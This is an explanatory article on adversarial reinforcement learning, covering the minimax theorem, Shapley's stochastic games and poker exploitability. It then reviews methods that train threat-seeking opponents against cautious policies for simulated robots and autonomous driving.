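# Training a threat-seeking policy against a cautious one: what minimax and self-play guarantee, and whether disagreement signals uncertainty

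## What game do the two policies play, and what does the minimax theorem promise?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The system learns a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network. A policy trained only under ordinary conditions can do badly when something works against it, so developers sometimes use adversarial training, in which the policy trains alongside an opponent whose reward rises whenever the policy's falls. The cautious policy (also called the protagonist, defender or conservative policy) trains to do well in the worst case. Its opponent, the threat-seeking policy (also called the adversary or attacker), trains to make the cautious policy do badly.

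*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2021) lists several uses of such contests, including programs that learn Go and poker by playing themselves and classifiers that withstand tampering with their inputs. The usual mathematical justification is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games between two players with exactly opposed interests. The theorem is strong, but it is easy to read too much into it, and a small numerical example helps show what it does and doesn't guarantee.

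### An inspection game

In a simple example, a software agent handles the attachments that arrive in a company's mailbox. It can proceed, which means opening a file at once, or inspect the file first. The threat-seeking policy decides whether the file carries an attack. Opening a clean file at once is worth 2 to the company, and opening a malicious one is worth −4. Inspecting a malicious file is worth 1, because the company can then block the sender. Inspecting a clean file is worth 0, because the delay cancels the gain. The numbers are illustrative, but any numbers in the same order would give the same kind of game.

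| Payoff to the cautious policy | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −4 | 2 |
| Inspect | 1 | 0 |

The threat-seeking policy receives the same amounts with the sign reversed. This makes the game zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) describes the standard set-up. One player picks a row of the table, the other simultaneously picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the payment. The rows and columns are the players' pure strategies.

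A strategy's guaranteed value is the least it can expect to earn, whatever the opponent does. Always proceeding has a guaranteed value of −4 and always inspecting has one of 0, so 0 is the most the cautious policy can secure with a pure strategy. If the attacker always attacks, the cautious policy can earn at most 1, by inspecting, and if the attacker never attacks, the cautious policy can earn 2. The lowest limit the attacker can impose with a pure strategy is therefore 1. Which policy gains the difference between 0 and 1 depends on which one learns the other's choice first.

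No pair of pure strategies is stable either. When the agent proceeds and the file is malicious, the agent does better to start inspecting. Once it inspects, the attacker does better to stop attacking. Then inspection is a waste of time, the agent goes back to proceeding, and the attacks resume. (Two policies that learn by reacting to each other can go round this very loop in training.)

The players can close the gap with mixed strategies, which pick among the pure strategies at random with set probabilities. Suppose the cautious policy proceeds with probability p and inspects with probability 1 − p. Its expected payoff is −4p + (1 − p) = 1 − 5p against an attack and 2p against a clean file. Its guaranteed value is the smaller of the two. As p grows from 0, 2p rises and 1 − 5p falls, so the guaranteed value is highest where they are equal, at p = 1/7, which gives 2/7.

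The attacker can make the same calculation. If it attacks with probability q, the cautious policy's expected payoff is 2 − 6q from proceeding and q from inspecting, and it will choose whichever is larger. The attacker minimizes that larger payoff by setting q = 2/7, where both options again yield 2/7. The cautious policy can therefore guarantee itself an expected payoff of 2/7, and the attacker can keep it from getting more, so 2/7 is the value of the game.

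A best response is the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent. Against always attacking, the cautious policy's best response is to inspect. An equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium) is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The pair p = 1/7 and q = 2/7 is an equilibrium. Each player is indifferent among its options there, because the other's probabilities give them all the same expected payoff. The cautious policy still has a reason to stay at p = 1/7, because the attacker could exploit any other value.

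*Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search (2018)* defines a strategy's exploitability as the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against a best-responding opponent. The value here is 2/7. Always inspecting guarantees 0, so its exploitability is 2/7, while always proceeding guarantees only −4, so its exploitability is about 4.3. Tossing a fair coin between the two guarantees only −1.5, for an exploitability of about 1.8, so randomizing with the wrong probabilities can be far worse than always inspecting.

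Published exploitability figures do not all use this definition. Many researchers measure a pair of strategies instead of a single one, using how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) adds the two gains, while *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages them. Suppose the agent always proceeds and the attacker never attacks. The agent could gain nothing by switching, but the attacker could move the payoff from 2 to −4, a gain of 6. The pair's exploitability is then 6 by the first convention and 3 by the second. Under both, an exploitability of zero means the pair is an equilibrium.

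### The theorem and its conditions

Von Neumann's theorem is that what happened in the inspection game happens in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Write y for a mixed strategy of the player who wants a high payoff, x for a mixed strategy of the player who wants a low one, and f(y, x) for the expected payoff. Then

max over y of [min over x of f(y, x)] = min over x of [max over y of f(y, x)].

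The left side is the highest payoff the cautious player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest cap the attacker can put on that payoff. The left side never exceeds the right in any game. The minimax theorem shows that the two are equal with mixed strategies, so the order in which the players choose their strategies no longer matters, as Gidel and colleagues note.

One of several ways to prove the theorem uses linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. In the inspection game, the cautious policy chooses p to maximise a number u, subject to 1 − 5p ≥ u and 2p ≥ u. The attacker's problem has the same form. Von Stengel shows that the two problems are duals, so their optimal values are equal by a standard theorem of linear programming. This method also lets ordinary software solve any finite game small enough to write down as a table.

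A proof by Loomis, which von Stengel would like to see in every textbook, uses very little mathematical machinery. Let u be the cautious player's best floor and v the attacker's lowest ceiling. We want to show that u = v. This is trivial for a game with one row and one column, so assume that the theorem holds for all smaller tables, and take optimal strategies for both players. If every row gives exactly v against the attacker's strategy and every column gives exactly u against the cautious player's, then the payoff when the two strategies meet is both u and v, so they are equal. Otherwise, some row gives less than v or some column gives more than u. Suppose it is a row, and delete it. The smaller game has a value w by assumption, and w is at most u because losing an option cannot help the cautious player. If w were below v, the attacker in the full game could shift its strategy slightly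 towards its optimal strategy in the smaller game. Every remaining row would then give less than v, and so would the deleted row if the shift were small enough. This contradicts the choice of v as the lowest ceiling, so w is at least v. Since w is at most u and u is at most v, all three are equal. If the option is a column, the same argument works with the players exchanged.

Many contests do not come as a finite table. A policy that steers a car picks an angle from a continuum. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved the version that covers such cases. He assumed that

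- each player's set of strategies is convex (any blend of two strategies is also a strategy) and compact (in ordinary finite-dimensional space, closed and bounded);
- the payoff is quasi-concave in the maximiser's strategy and quasi-convex in the minimiser's;
- the payoff is upper semi-continuous in the maximiser's strategy and lower semi-continuous in the minimiser's, which rules out certain sudden jumps.

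A function is quasi-concave if, for any threshold, the strategies that earn at least that much form a convex set. Every concave function is quasi-concave, and most applied work relies on a continuous payoff that is concave in one player's strategy and convex in the other's. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition*, for instance, uses this form for a defender and an attacker who compete over how much secret information leaks from a system. Sion also showed that only one of the two strategy sets needs to be compact.

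Mixed strategies over a finite table always meet these conditions. A blend of two probability distributions is also a probability distribution, and the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so it is both concave and convex. The pure inspection game did not meet the conditions because a set of two separate options is not convex.

Each condition matters. Suppose two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and the payoff is the squared distance between the numbers. The maximiser chooses x and the minimiser chooses y. This payoff is convex in x, but the theorem requires it to be concave. If the maximiser commits first, the minimiser can match x and hold the payoff to 0. If the minimiser commits first, its best choice is 1/2, and the maximiser then gets 1/4 by choosing 0 or 1. The order of commitment stops mattering if the players can mix, because a maximiser that plays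 0 and 1 with equal probability earns at least 1/4 on average against every y.

Mixing does not always help. Suppose each player names a whole number, with no upper limit, and the player with the larger number wins 1 from the other. Whatever distribution a player settles on, the opponent can name a number large enough to win almost always. The floor is therefore −1 and the ceiling is 1, a gap that is possible because the strategy sets are not compact. Jumps in the payoff can also leave a gap. Sion gives an example on the interval from 0 to 1 that satisfies every condition except continuity. The payoff is 0 if the minimiser plays 0 and the maximiser plays below 1/2, or if the minimiser plays 1 and the maximiser plays 1/2 or above. Otherwise it is 1. Whoever chooses last can always get the payoff they want, so the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1.

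These failures matter for trained policies because training adjusts the weights of a neural network, and, as Gidel and colleagues point out, the payoff is generally not concave or convex in those weights.

### Games that pass through many states

The mailbox agent makes one choice about each file, but most agents act repeatedly, and their actions change the circumstances they face next. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) extended the minimax result to repeated play of this kind. According to *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015), Shapley's was the first general dynamic model of a game.

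*Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) explains Shapley's model step by step. The model has finitely many states, each with its own payoff table. The two players choose simultaneously, and their choices determine the payment and the probabilities of the next state. After every pair of choices, the game ends with probability at least s, where s > 0. If no single payment is larger than M, the expected total is at most M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s, so it is finite however long play goes on.

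Shapley's method is to fold the future into the present. Suppose that one already knew what each state was worth to the player who wants a high payoff. To every entry in the current table one could add the expected worth of the state that comes next. The result is an ordinary one-shot game, and by von Neumann's theorem it has a value. The correct worths are the ones that reproduce themselves under this operation:

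V(k) = value of the table with entries a(i, j) + Σ P(next state is l | k, i, j) · V(l).

Here a(i, j) is the immediate payment in state k, and the sum runs over all states l in which the game goes on. Exactly one set of such numbers exists. If every entry of a table changes by at most d, the value of the table changes by at most d. The values of future states have a total weight of at most 1 − s, so applying the operation to two different sets of guesses reduces the largest difference between them to at most 1 − s times its previous size. Repeating the operation therefore makes all sets of guesses converge to the same numbers.

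The mailbox shows how this changes behaviour. Let the agent handle one attachment after another. If it opens a malicious file, it loses 4 and the game is over. In every other case the game goes on with probability 0.9. With V for the worth of being still in operation, the table becomes:

| Payoff including the future | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −4 | 2 + 0.9V |
| Inspect | 1 + 0.9V | 0.9V |

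With an initial guess of V = 0, the table is the original one, and its value is 2/7, or about 0.29. Substituting 0.29 for V gives a new table with value 0.53, and the next round gives 0.75. The values converge to V = 20/9, about 2.22. There, 0.9V is exactly 2, so the entries are −4 and 4 in the upper row and 3 and 2 in the lower. In equilibrium, the agent proceeds with probability 1/9 and the attacker attacks with probability 2/9. The agent proceeds less often than in the one-shot game, where the probability is 1/7, because it now has future payoff to lose. After t rounds, the error is at most (1 − s)ᵗ · M/s. With s = 0.1 and M = 4, this bound is about 0.001 after 100 rounds.

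Shapley also showed that both players have optimal strategies that are stationary, meaning that the probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how play reached it. A stationary strategy is a policy that maps the current state to probabilities over actions, so a player in these games loses nothing by using a policy without memory. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, notes that by a theorem of Kuhn, strategies that randomize at each step, as a policy does, are equivalent to mixed strategies, which pick a complete plan of play at random before the start. For each strategy of one kind, there is one of the other that produces the same probabilities against every opponent.

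Renault also treats the form that reinforcement learning uses, where play never ends and later payoffs count for less. The same kind of equation holds, and both players still have stationary optimal strategies, which depend only on the current state. With a fixed number of rounds, the best probabilities may also depend on the round. Mertens and Neyman proved in *Stochastic games have a value* that finite games of this type have a value even without an end or any discounting.

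All this assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that both players see the current state. Poker is outside Shapley's model because its cards are hidden. It is still a finite game, so von Neumann's theorem applies in principle, but the table would be enormous because each row would be a complete plan for every possible hand.

### The floor and its limits

The theorem therefore guarantees that if a cautious policy plays its part of an equilibrium, its expected payoff is at least the value of the game against every strategy the game allows the opponent. This holds even if the opponent is brilliant or knows the policy's probabilities exactly. It also holds if the opponent isn't hostile, because the guarantee covers everything the opponent could do. The guarantee depends on the game being zero-sum. Fink later proved that stationary equilibria also exist in games with many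 players and partly shared interests, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, but in such games a player who keeps to an equilibrium can end up worse off when another player departs from it.

The floor applies to the average payoff, so single outcomes can fall below it. In the one-shot mailbox game at equilibrium, the agent opens a malicious file in 2 cases out of 49, or about 4% of the time, and loses the full 4 each time. A developer who cannot tolerate even one such loss has either put the wrong number in the payoff table or wants something other than a good expected payoff.

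The guarantee also depends on hiding the agent's randomly drawn action until the opponent has acted. In von Stengel's set-up, the opponent may know the mixed strategy but not the action drawn from it. If the attacker can see that action before choosing its own, it attacks whenever the agent is about to proceed and holds off otherwise, and the agent's expected payoff drops from 2/7 to −4/7. The agent's guaranteed value also falls to 0 if its network outputs the correct probabilities, 1/7 and 6/7, but the software around it always takes the likelier action, because the agent is then playing the pure strategy "inspect".

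Against weak opponents, the theorem still guarantees only the value of the game. In the inspection game, the equilibrium strategy earns 2/7 against every attacker. An agent that noticed the attacker's habits could earn 2 by always proceeding against one that never attacks, or 1 by always inspecting against one that always attacks. But an agent that switches to always proceeding is guaranteed only −4 if it has misread the attacker. *StratFormer* (2026), which studies programs that adapt to their opponents at poker, describes this as a tradeoff between safety and exploitation. Measuring a policy by its results against a fixed set of opponents has the opposite weakness. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* warns that it can reward brittle agents that have merely found those opponents' flaws.

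A more serious gap, for anyone who wants to deploy a policy, is that the theorem's guarantee covers only the game as specified. Suppose the attacker has a third option missing from the table, a malicious file that inspection usually misses, with a payoff of −4 if the agent proceeds and −3 if it inspects. The old equilibrium strategy then guarantees only about −3.1. Or suppose the table has the right moves, but the damage from opening a malicious file is 10 rather than 4. The old strategy, which proceeds with probability p = 1/7, then guarantees −4/7, while proceeding with probability 1/13 would guarantee 2/13.

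Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured this effect in real programs. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to solve. The leading programs of the time instead solved a smaller game, with only a handful of bet sizes and with similar hands grouped together, and treated any other bet as the nearest size in that game. Lisý and Bowling tested them with an opponent that looks one move ahead and assumes that nobody will bet after that. Because this opponent plays legal poker, its winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent would win.

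Their clearest example is a program that distinguished every hand but was built with only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and bet everything. It was close to an equilibrium in that four-action game, where a perfect opponent could win only 90 thousandths of a big blind (the compulsory opening bet) per hand from it. The short-sighted opponent, limited to the same four actions, lost 536 thousandths per hand. When Lisý and Bowling let that opponent use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds of betting, it won 2,403. A gentler rule for interpreting unfamiliar bets reduced the program's loss only to 1,981. Folding every hand loses 750, so a strategy whose guaranteed result was nearly optimal in the four-action game did worse than always folding once its opponent could bet other amounts.

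Leaving out distinctions between hands does as much harm as leaving out moves. The four competition programs in the same tests treated similar hands as identical, and each could lose more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, mostly to bet sizes they were built to handle. They had looked excellent in tournament play, where the best three programs of 2016 finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another. One of them, Slumbot, had beaten another, Act1, at the table, but Act1 was less exploitable in the tests. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports the same pattern for programs built on simplified games, all of which were more exploitable than a player who always folds.

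The theorem establishes that an optimal strategy exists, but finding one can be hard. Linear programming is enough for a small table. For limit hold'em, the poker variant with fixed bet sizes and about 10¹⁴ decision points, Bowling, Burch and colleagues needed a new algorithm to reach a strategy that is optimal for all practical purposes (*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, 2015). By Lisý and Bowling's account, the computation took over 900 processor-years and the strategy fills 11 terabytes. Checking a strategy is also hard, because measuring its exploitability requires a best response to it. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) notes that nobody can compute an exact best response in games much larger than limit hold'em, so researchers train an opponent to approximate one. If that opponent wins, it has exposed a real weakness in the strategy, but if it fails to win, it may only mean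 that the opponent was not good enough.

Kuhn and Tucker long ago listed finding a general method for solving games with infinitely many strategies as an open problem, and *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* (2023) describes it as only partially resolved. Developers of neural-network policies mostly work without such a method. They train the two policies against each other and hope that the pair settles near an equilibrium, but the theorems of von Neumann, Sion and Shapley don't guarantee that it will.

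## How are a threat-seeking and a cautious policy trained against each other?

Robots usually learn to move in a simulator, where a fall does no damage. But no simulator has exactly the right masses and friction, so a policy that learned to walk on simulated carpet may slip on real ice. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating all such errors as forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is like an extra push against the robot's feet. A policy that can withstand any push up to some limit should then cope with many of the simulator's errors. Nobody can try every possible push, so Pinto and colleagues train a second policy to find the harmful ones.

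### Training with one side frozen

The two policies act in the same simulation. At each time step, both observe the state and choose actions simultaneously. The cautious policy moves the robot's joints, while the threat-seeking policy applies forces to chosen points, such as the feet. The simulator uses both actions to compute the next state and a reward r, for example for moving forward. The cautious policy receives r and the threat-seeking policy receives −r. This is a zero-sum game like Shapley's, but with continuous states and actions.

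Training then alternates between the two sides:

1. Give both networks random starting weights.
2. Freeze the threat-seeking policy. Run a batch of episodes, and use the states, the cautious policy's actions and its rewards to improve the cautious policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Do this for a set number of updates.
3. Freeze the cautious policy, and improve the threat-seeking policy in the same way from its own actions and rewards.
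4. Go back to step 2.

A frozen opponent is part of the environment, so each phase is an ordinary learning problem that moves one policy towards a best response to the other. Pinto and colleagues chose this method because the computation needed to solve for an equilibrium at every step grows exponentially with the number of actions. They do not prove that the alternation converges, and the loop in the inspection game is a reason to doubt that it always does.

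The opponent has to keep learning because the cautious policy could adapt to the habits of a fixed one. Developers also have to decide what the opponent may do. The simplest choice is to give it the same controls as the cautious policy, which Pinto and colleagues compare to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. They preferred to have the opponent target the robot's weak points, and they note that in a simulator it could also change the robot's mass or the friction during a run. They also cap the opponent's force. With a cap of zero, the method reduces to ordinary training, and with a very high cap, the robot never succeeds and has nothing to learn from. "Worst case" here therefore means the worst the opponent can do with the powers the developer gave it.

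Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated bodies, training 50 policies for each task. On the four harder tasks, policies trained against an opponent earned more reward on average than policies trained without one, even when tested without disturbances. Adversarial training also raised the best policy's score from 5,093 to 5,444 for a two-legged "half-cheetah" and from 5,418 to 5,854 for a walker, but slightly lowered it for a hopper and a swimmer.

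They also froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it, which is the approximate best-response test from the previous section. The adversarially trained policies held up better, which is partly to be expected because they had trained against similar opponents. These policies also did better in the tests with altered mass and friction, which are more informative because the opponents in training had only applied forces.

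The threat-seeking policies learned some sensible tactics. When a cart was moving fast with its pole upright, they pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. Pushing the other way would have worked less well, because the cart could have just slowed down.

The recipe is still in use. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies it almost unchanged to small unmanned aircraft, with a newer learning algorithm for the updates. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) keeps the alternation but rewards both sides for acting randomly. Its method, QARL, starts with an imprecise opponent and gradually makes it more exact.

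### A risk-averse driver and a risk-seeking opponent

The 2017 method trains both policies only to maximize expected reward. A rare crash barely changes an average, so training does little to push the opponent toward causing one. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) therefore explicitly trains one policy to avoid risk and the other to seek it.

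The two policies drive a car round a track in the racing simulator TORCS, using only camera images. Both can steer, accelerate and brake, through the same nine actions. They take turns, with the driver controlling the car for ten steps and then the adversary for one. The driver receives a small reward for progress along the road and −2.5 when the car is damaged or stuck. The adversary's reward is the negative of the driver's.

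Each side relies on a critic, a learned estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward that follows from action a in state s. Pan and colleagues give each side an ensemble of ten critics. The ten share the layers that process the image, but each has its own final layers (a "head") and learns from its own random selection of the data. Where the heads give different answers, their variance measures the disagreement. The driver subtracts that variance from the value of an action, and the adversary adds it:

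Driver: Q̂_P(s, a) = Q_P(s, a) − λ_P · Var_k[Q_P^k(s, a)]

Adversary: Q̂_A(s, a) = Q_A(s, a) + λ_A · Var_k[Q_A^k(s, a)]

Here k indexes the ten heads, and the weights λ_P and λ_A are both 0.1. Q_A estimates the adversary's future reward, which is the negative of the driver's.

Suppose the driver's heads assign staying in the middle of the track a value of 2.0, with a variance of 0.5, and cutting a corner a value of 2.3, with a variance of 6. Without the variance term, the driver would cut the corner. The variance term changes the values to 1.95 and 1.7, so the driver stays in the middle. If the adversary's critics assign exactly opposite values with the same variances, the term also switches the adversary's choice from the middle (−2.0 against −2.3) to the corner (−1.7 against −1.95).

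The variance terms affect only the choice of actions during training. The rule for updating the critics uses the unmodified values, and during testing the driver picks the action with the highest mean value. The trained driver therefore doesn't avoid actions on which its critics disagree. Any caution it has comes from the experience that the two modified policies generated.

The adversary also joins training late. When Pan and colleagues introduced it at the start, the driver could not earn any reward, so they first trained the driver alone for 550,000 steps. By then, it had almost stopped taking random exploratory actions.

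They then compared six ways of training a driver, testing each under three conditions. The figures are average crash penalties per episode, so values closer to zero are better.

| Training | No disturbance | Random disturbance | Adversarial disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single critic, undisturbed | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble, undisturbed | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random disturbance | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
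| Ensemble, random disturbance, risk term for the driver | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary, risk terms for both | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With each penalty worth 2.5, the plain learner averaged 1.6 penalties per episode under adversarial disturbance. Adversarial training without the risk terms averaged 0.4, and the full method averaged 0.04.

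For a driver trained with random disturbances, the risk term reduced the penalty under random disturbance from −1.0 to −0.4, but under adversarial disturbance only from −2.1 to −2.0. The penalty under adversarial disturbance fell substantially only when the driver had also trained with a risk-seeking adversary, which suggests that the adversary's search for danger mattered more than the driver's caution. But Pan and colleagues switched on both terms together in that comparison, so their effects cannot be separated from the table. The figures are also averages of the best results, with no measure of how much training runs varied. The test adversary is described only as "trained", so it may not have been the strongest opponent for each finished driver.

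### Do equal weights make the game zero-sum?

Pan and colleagues write that the interaction becomes a zero-sum game when λ_A = λ_P. This is easy to check by adding the two formulas, with λ for the common weight:

Q̂_P + Q̂_A = (Q_P + Q_A) + λ · (Var[Q_A] − Var[Q_P]).

For the sum to be zero in general, the two value estimates must be exact opposites and the two variances must be equal. Using equal weights doesn't guarantee either condition. If the values are 3 and −3 but the variances are 2 for the driver and 6 for the adversary, the modified values are 2.8 and −2.4, which add up to 0.4.

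The adversary's critics probably disagree more than the driver's, at least early on, because they have less data to learn from. Each side has its own network and stores only its own experience, and the driver acts ten times as often and has a head start of 550,000 steps.

The rewards are r and −r, so the game is zero-sum in rewards whatever the weights are. Equal weights alone don't make the modified values sum to zero. The claim would be true if the two policies shared a single ensemble and the adversary used the driver's heads with their signs reversed. The variances would then match, and Q̂_A would equal −Q̂_P for every action.

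An adversary that favours actions on which its critics disagree may choose one of these over the most damaging action. It is then not a best response to the driver, so the driver's score in a test against it isn't a lower bound on the driver's score against other opponents.

The word "risk" is also misleading. Suppose that an action leads to a reward of 1 half the time and a crash worth −2.5 otherwise. Its average is −0.75 and its variance about 3.1. If ten heads each estimated the average from their own n independent trials, the variance between their estimates would be around 3.1/n: 0.31 after ten trials and 0.003 after a thousand. The action is as dangerous as ever, but the penalty for it has almost disappeared. A harmless action that the driver has rarely tried could carry a larger penalty. Ensemble variance therefore mixes the randomness of outcomes with epistemic uncertainty, meaning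 uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge and that more data could reduce. (Neural networks follow this formula only loosely, and how well their disagreement predicts mistakes is an empirical matter.)

### Should training reward disagreement or suppress it?

Two recent methods from one research group handle disagreement between critics in opposite ways. Both build on QARL and soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a policy network alongside two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because learned critics tend to overestimate.

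Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, replaced the pair with five critics for each side. They also varied the critics' starting weights and internal functions to keep them from converging on the same answers. Both policies then use the value

Q = mean + β · (standard deviation), where β = 0.85 · e^(−3n/N) + 0.15.

Here n is the current round of training and N, the total number of rounds, is 200. The weight β falls from 1 to about 0.19, so both policies favor actions their critics disagree about, strongly at first and only weakly by the end. The bonus has the same sign as in the 2019 method for the threat-seeking policy, but the opposite sign for the cautious one. Even with perfectly matched ensembles, the two modified values would therefore add up to 2β times the standard deviation instead of zero. Unlike in the 2019 method, the bonus is also included in the targets that the critics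 learn from.

The argument for optimism is that an opponent already makes learning hard, and a pessimistic policy will reject good actions before trying them properly. Wu and colleagues tested three pessimistic versions, two that subtracted the standard deviation and one that took the lowest of the five critics' estimates. The optimistic version did better on all four simulated tasks. Performance levelled off or fell with more than about five critics.

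The later method, RACER, treats disagreement as a fault to correct. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, point out that an opponent's disturbances can push the two critics far apart. Always taking the lower estimate then makes the policy systematically too pessimistic. They add a penalty to each side's training loss:

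penalty = λ · average of (q₀ − q₁)² / (4(S + δ)),

where q₀ and q₁ are the two critics' estimates, S is their average size and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by S is meant to make the penalty suit tasks with large and small rewards alike. It does so only in part. If all rewards double, the penalty roughly doubles, but the main term in the loss, which is a squared error, quadruples.

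RACER also changes the opponent's reward from −r to −(r + R(s)), where R(s) grows as the robot gets closer to failure, for example as its torso drops below a set height. The two rewards now add up to −R(s), so the game is no longer zero-sum. Because the opponent loses reward when the robot is close to failure, it learns to ease off when the robot is about to fall. The rationale is that a robot lying on the ground learns nothing useful. On a running task, easing off in risky states gave better results than ignoring risk, and attacking harder in those states gave the worst results. Easing off in risky states is nearly the reverse of the 2019 design, although the two designs define risk differently.

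Both papers test a finished policy by freezing it and training a new opponent against it. Higher returns are better.

| Task | Best earlier adversarial method | UACER | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 257.7 | 342.0 | 299.9 |
| Cheetah, running | 292.9 | 312.6 | 310.1 |
| Hopper, hopping | 15.2 | 96.6 | not tested |
| Cart and pole, swing-up with sparse reward | 111.4 | 334.8 | not tested |
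| Hopper, standing | 153.4 | not tested | 190.1 |
| Cart and pole, balancing | 498.3 | not tested | 498.5 |

UACER's gains range from 7% on the cheetah to more than sixfold on the hopper. RACER's are smaller, at 16% on the walker, 24% on the standing hopper, 6% on the cheetah and almost nothing on the balancing task, where earlier methods left little room for improvement. Each figure comes from only five training runs, and some results vary widely between runs. For example, RACER's average of 190.1 on the standing hopper has a standard deviation of 190.7.

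Both papers report the same baseline scores on the two tasks they share, so the methods can be compared directly on those tasks. UACER, the older method, did better on both, though only barely on the cheetah task. RACER's comparison does not include UACER.

The evidence for the consistency penalty itself is uneven. Wu and colleagues tried four weights in tests with altered physics. A weight of 0.0001 gave the best average on all four tasks. Compared with no penalty, a weight of 0.001 did worse on all four tasks, but 0.01 did better on all four. There is no obvious reason for the effect to reverse twice, and with five runs per setting, chance is a plausible explanation.

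UACER comes with a theorem that its combined estimate converges to the true value, but the proof assumes that each critic is right on average, which is much of what needs to be shown. The proof then treats the mean of the critics as exactly right, which doesn't follow for five noisy critics. Wu and colleagues also write that their method inherits a guarantee of convergence to an equilibrium from the frameworks it builds on, including the 2017 method, but Pinto and colleagues never proved such a guarantee.

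### Adversarial training for driving

Driving is a natural application because serious accidents are rare in recorded traffic. A policy that learns from ordinary recordings is therefore trained on few examples of the situations that matter most.

Papers differ in how many times they repeat the training loop. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs it once. It trains a driver among rule-following cars, then trains adversarial cars against that driver, and finally trains a new driver among the adversarial cars. This avoids the instability of repeated alternation, but no opponent adapts to the final driver. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) alternates repeatedly to keep the driver from overfitting to one pattern of attack, and tests the driver on a left turn across traffic at an intersection.

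Designers also choose what to reward the attacker for. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) separates the attacker's goal from the driver's, so that the attacker concentrates on causing safety-critical events. It also constrains the driver's updates to keep learning stable. Separating the goals makes the game general-sum, so the minimax floor from the previous section no longer applies.

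*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) argues for the opposite choice. Its method, ADV-0, rewards the attacker for lowering the driver's total reward, which covers progress and comfort as well as safety. An attacker that only seeks collisions would miss other failures, such as a car that stalls at an intersection.

An unrestricted attacker would soon learn to drive in ways that no real car does. ADV-0 therefore starts from a model of traffic that learned from real recordings. For a given scene, the ideal attacker chooses a path Y for another vehicle with probability proportional to

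(probability of Y in the traffic model) × e^(−J/τ),

where J is the driver's total reward if the other vehicle takes path Y. A path is likely if it is both realistic and harmful. The temperature τ sets the balance. Near zero, the attacker nearly always picks the most harmful path available, and in the experiments this overwhelmed the driver early in training. At τ = 5, its choices hardly depended on harm at all. A value of 0.1 worked best.

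The attacker generates a limited number of paths, and a quick geometric calculation estimates how well the driver would do against each. The training procedure then compares pairs of paths and makes the attacker more likely to produce the more harmful one, with a penalty for deviating from the original traffic model. The driver trains against the updated attacker, and the cycle repeats.

The experiments used real traffic scenes in the MetaDrive simulator. Averaged over six learning algorithms and five kinds of test traffic, drivers trained with ADV-0 crashed in 24.0% of scenes, compared with 32.0% for those trained on plain recordings and 27.9% for those trained with CAT, an earlier adversarial method. Without the step that adjusts the attacker, ADV-0's crash rate was 25.8%, so most of the improvement over plain recordings came from selecting harmful paths rather than improving the attacker.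 ADV-0 also reduced the crash rates of two existing motion planners, from 35.7% to 26.3% and from 39.6% to 30.5%.

The benefit carried over to dangerous scenes from real driving records. With other cars able to react, the near-miss rate fell from 89.5% for drivers trained on plain recordings to 63.5% for the ADV-0 drivers. The ADV-0 drivers were still poor by any practical standard, crashing in 15.9% of scenes even in replayed ordinary traffic.

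ADV-0 also comes with two theoretical results. One is a lower bound on how well the driver will do in real traffic, provided that real traffic resembles the traffic model. The bound is the driver's expected reward against the attacker minus a penalty, which is

γ · V_max · √2 / (1 − γ) · √KL.

V_max is the largest possible total reward, γ is the discount factor (the weight on each step's reward relative to the one before), and KL measures how far the attacker has moved from the traffic model. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the penalty is about 140 · V_max · √KL. At a KL of 0.27, which the paper reports for its attacker after a long training run, the penalty is about 73 times the largest possible total reward. A bound that low guarantees nothing, but it gives a reason to keep the attacker close to real traffic.

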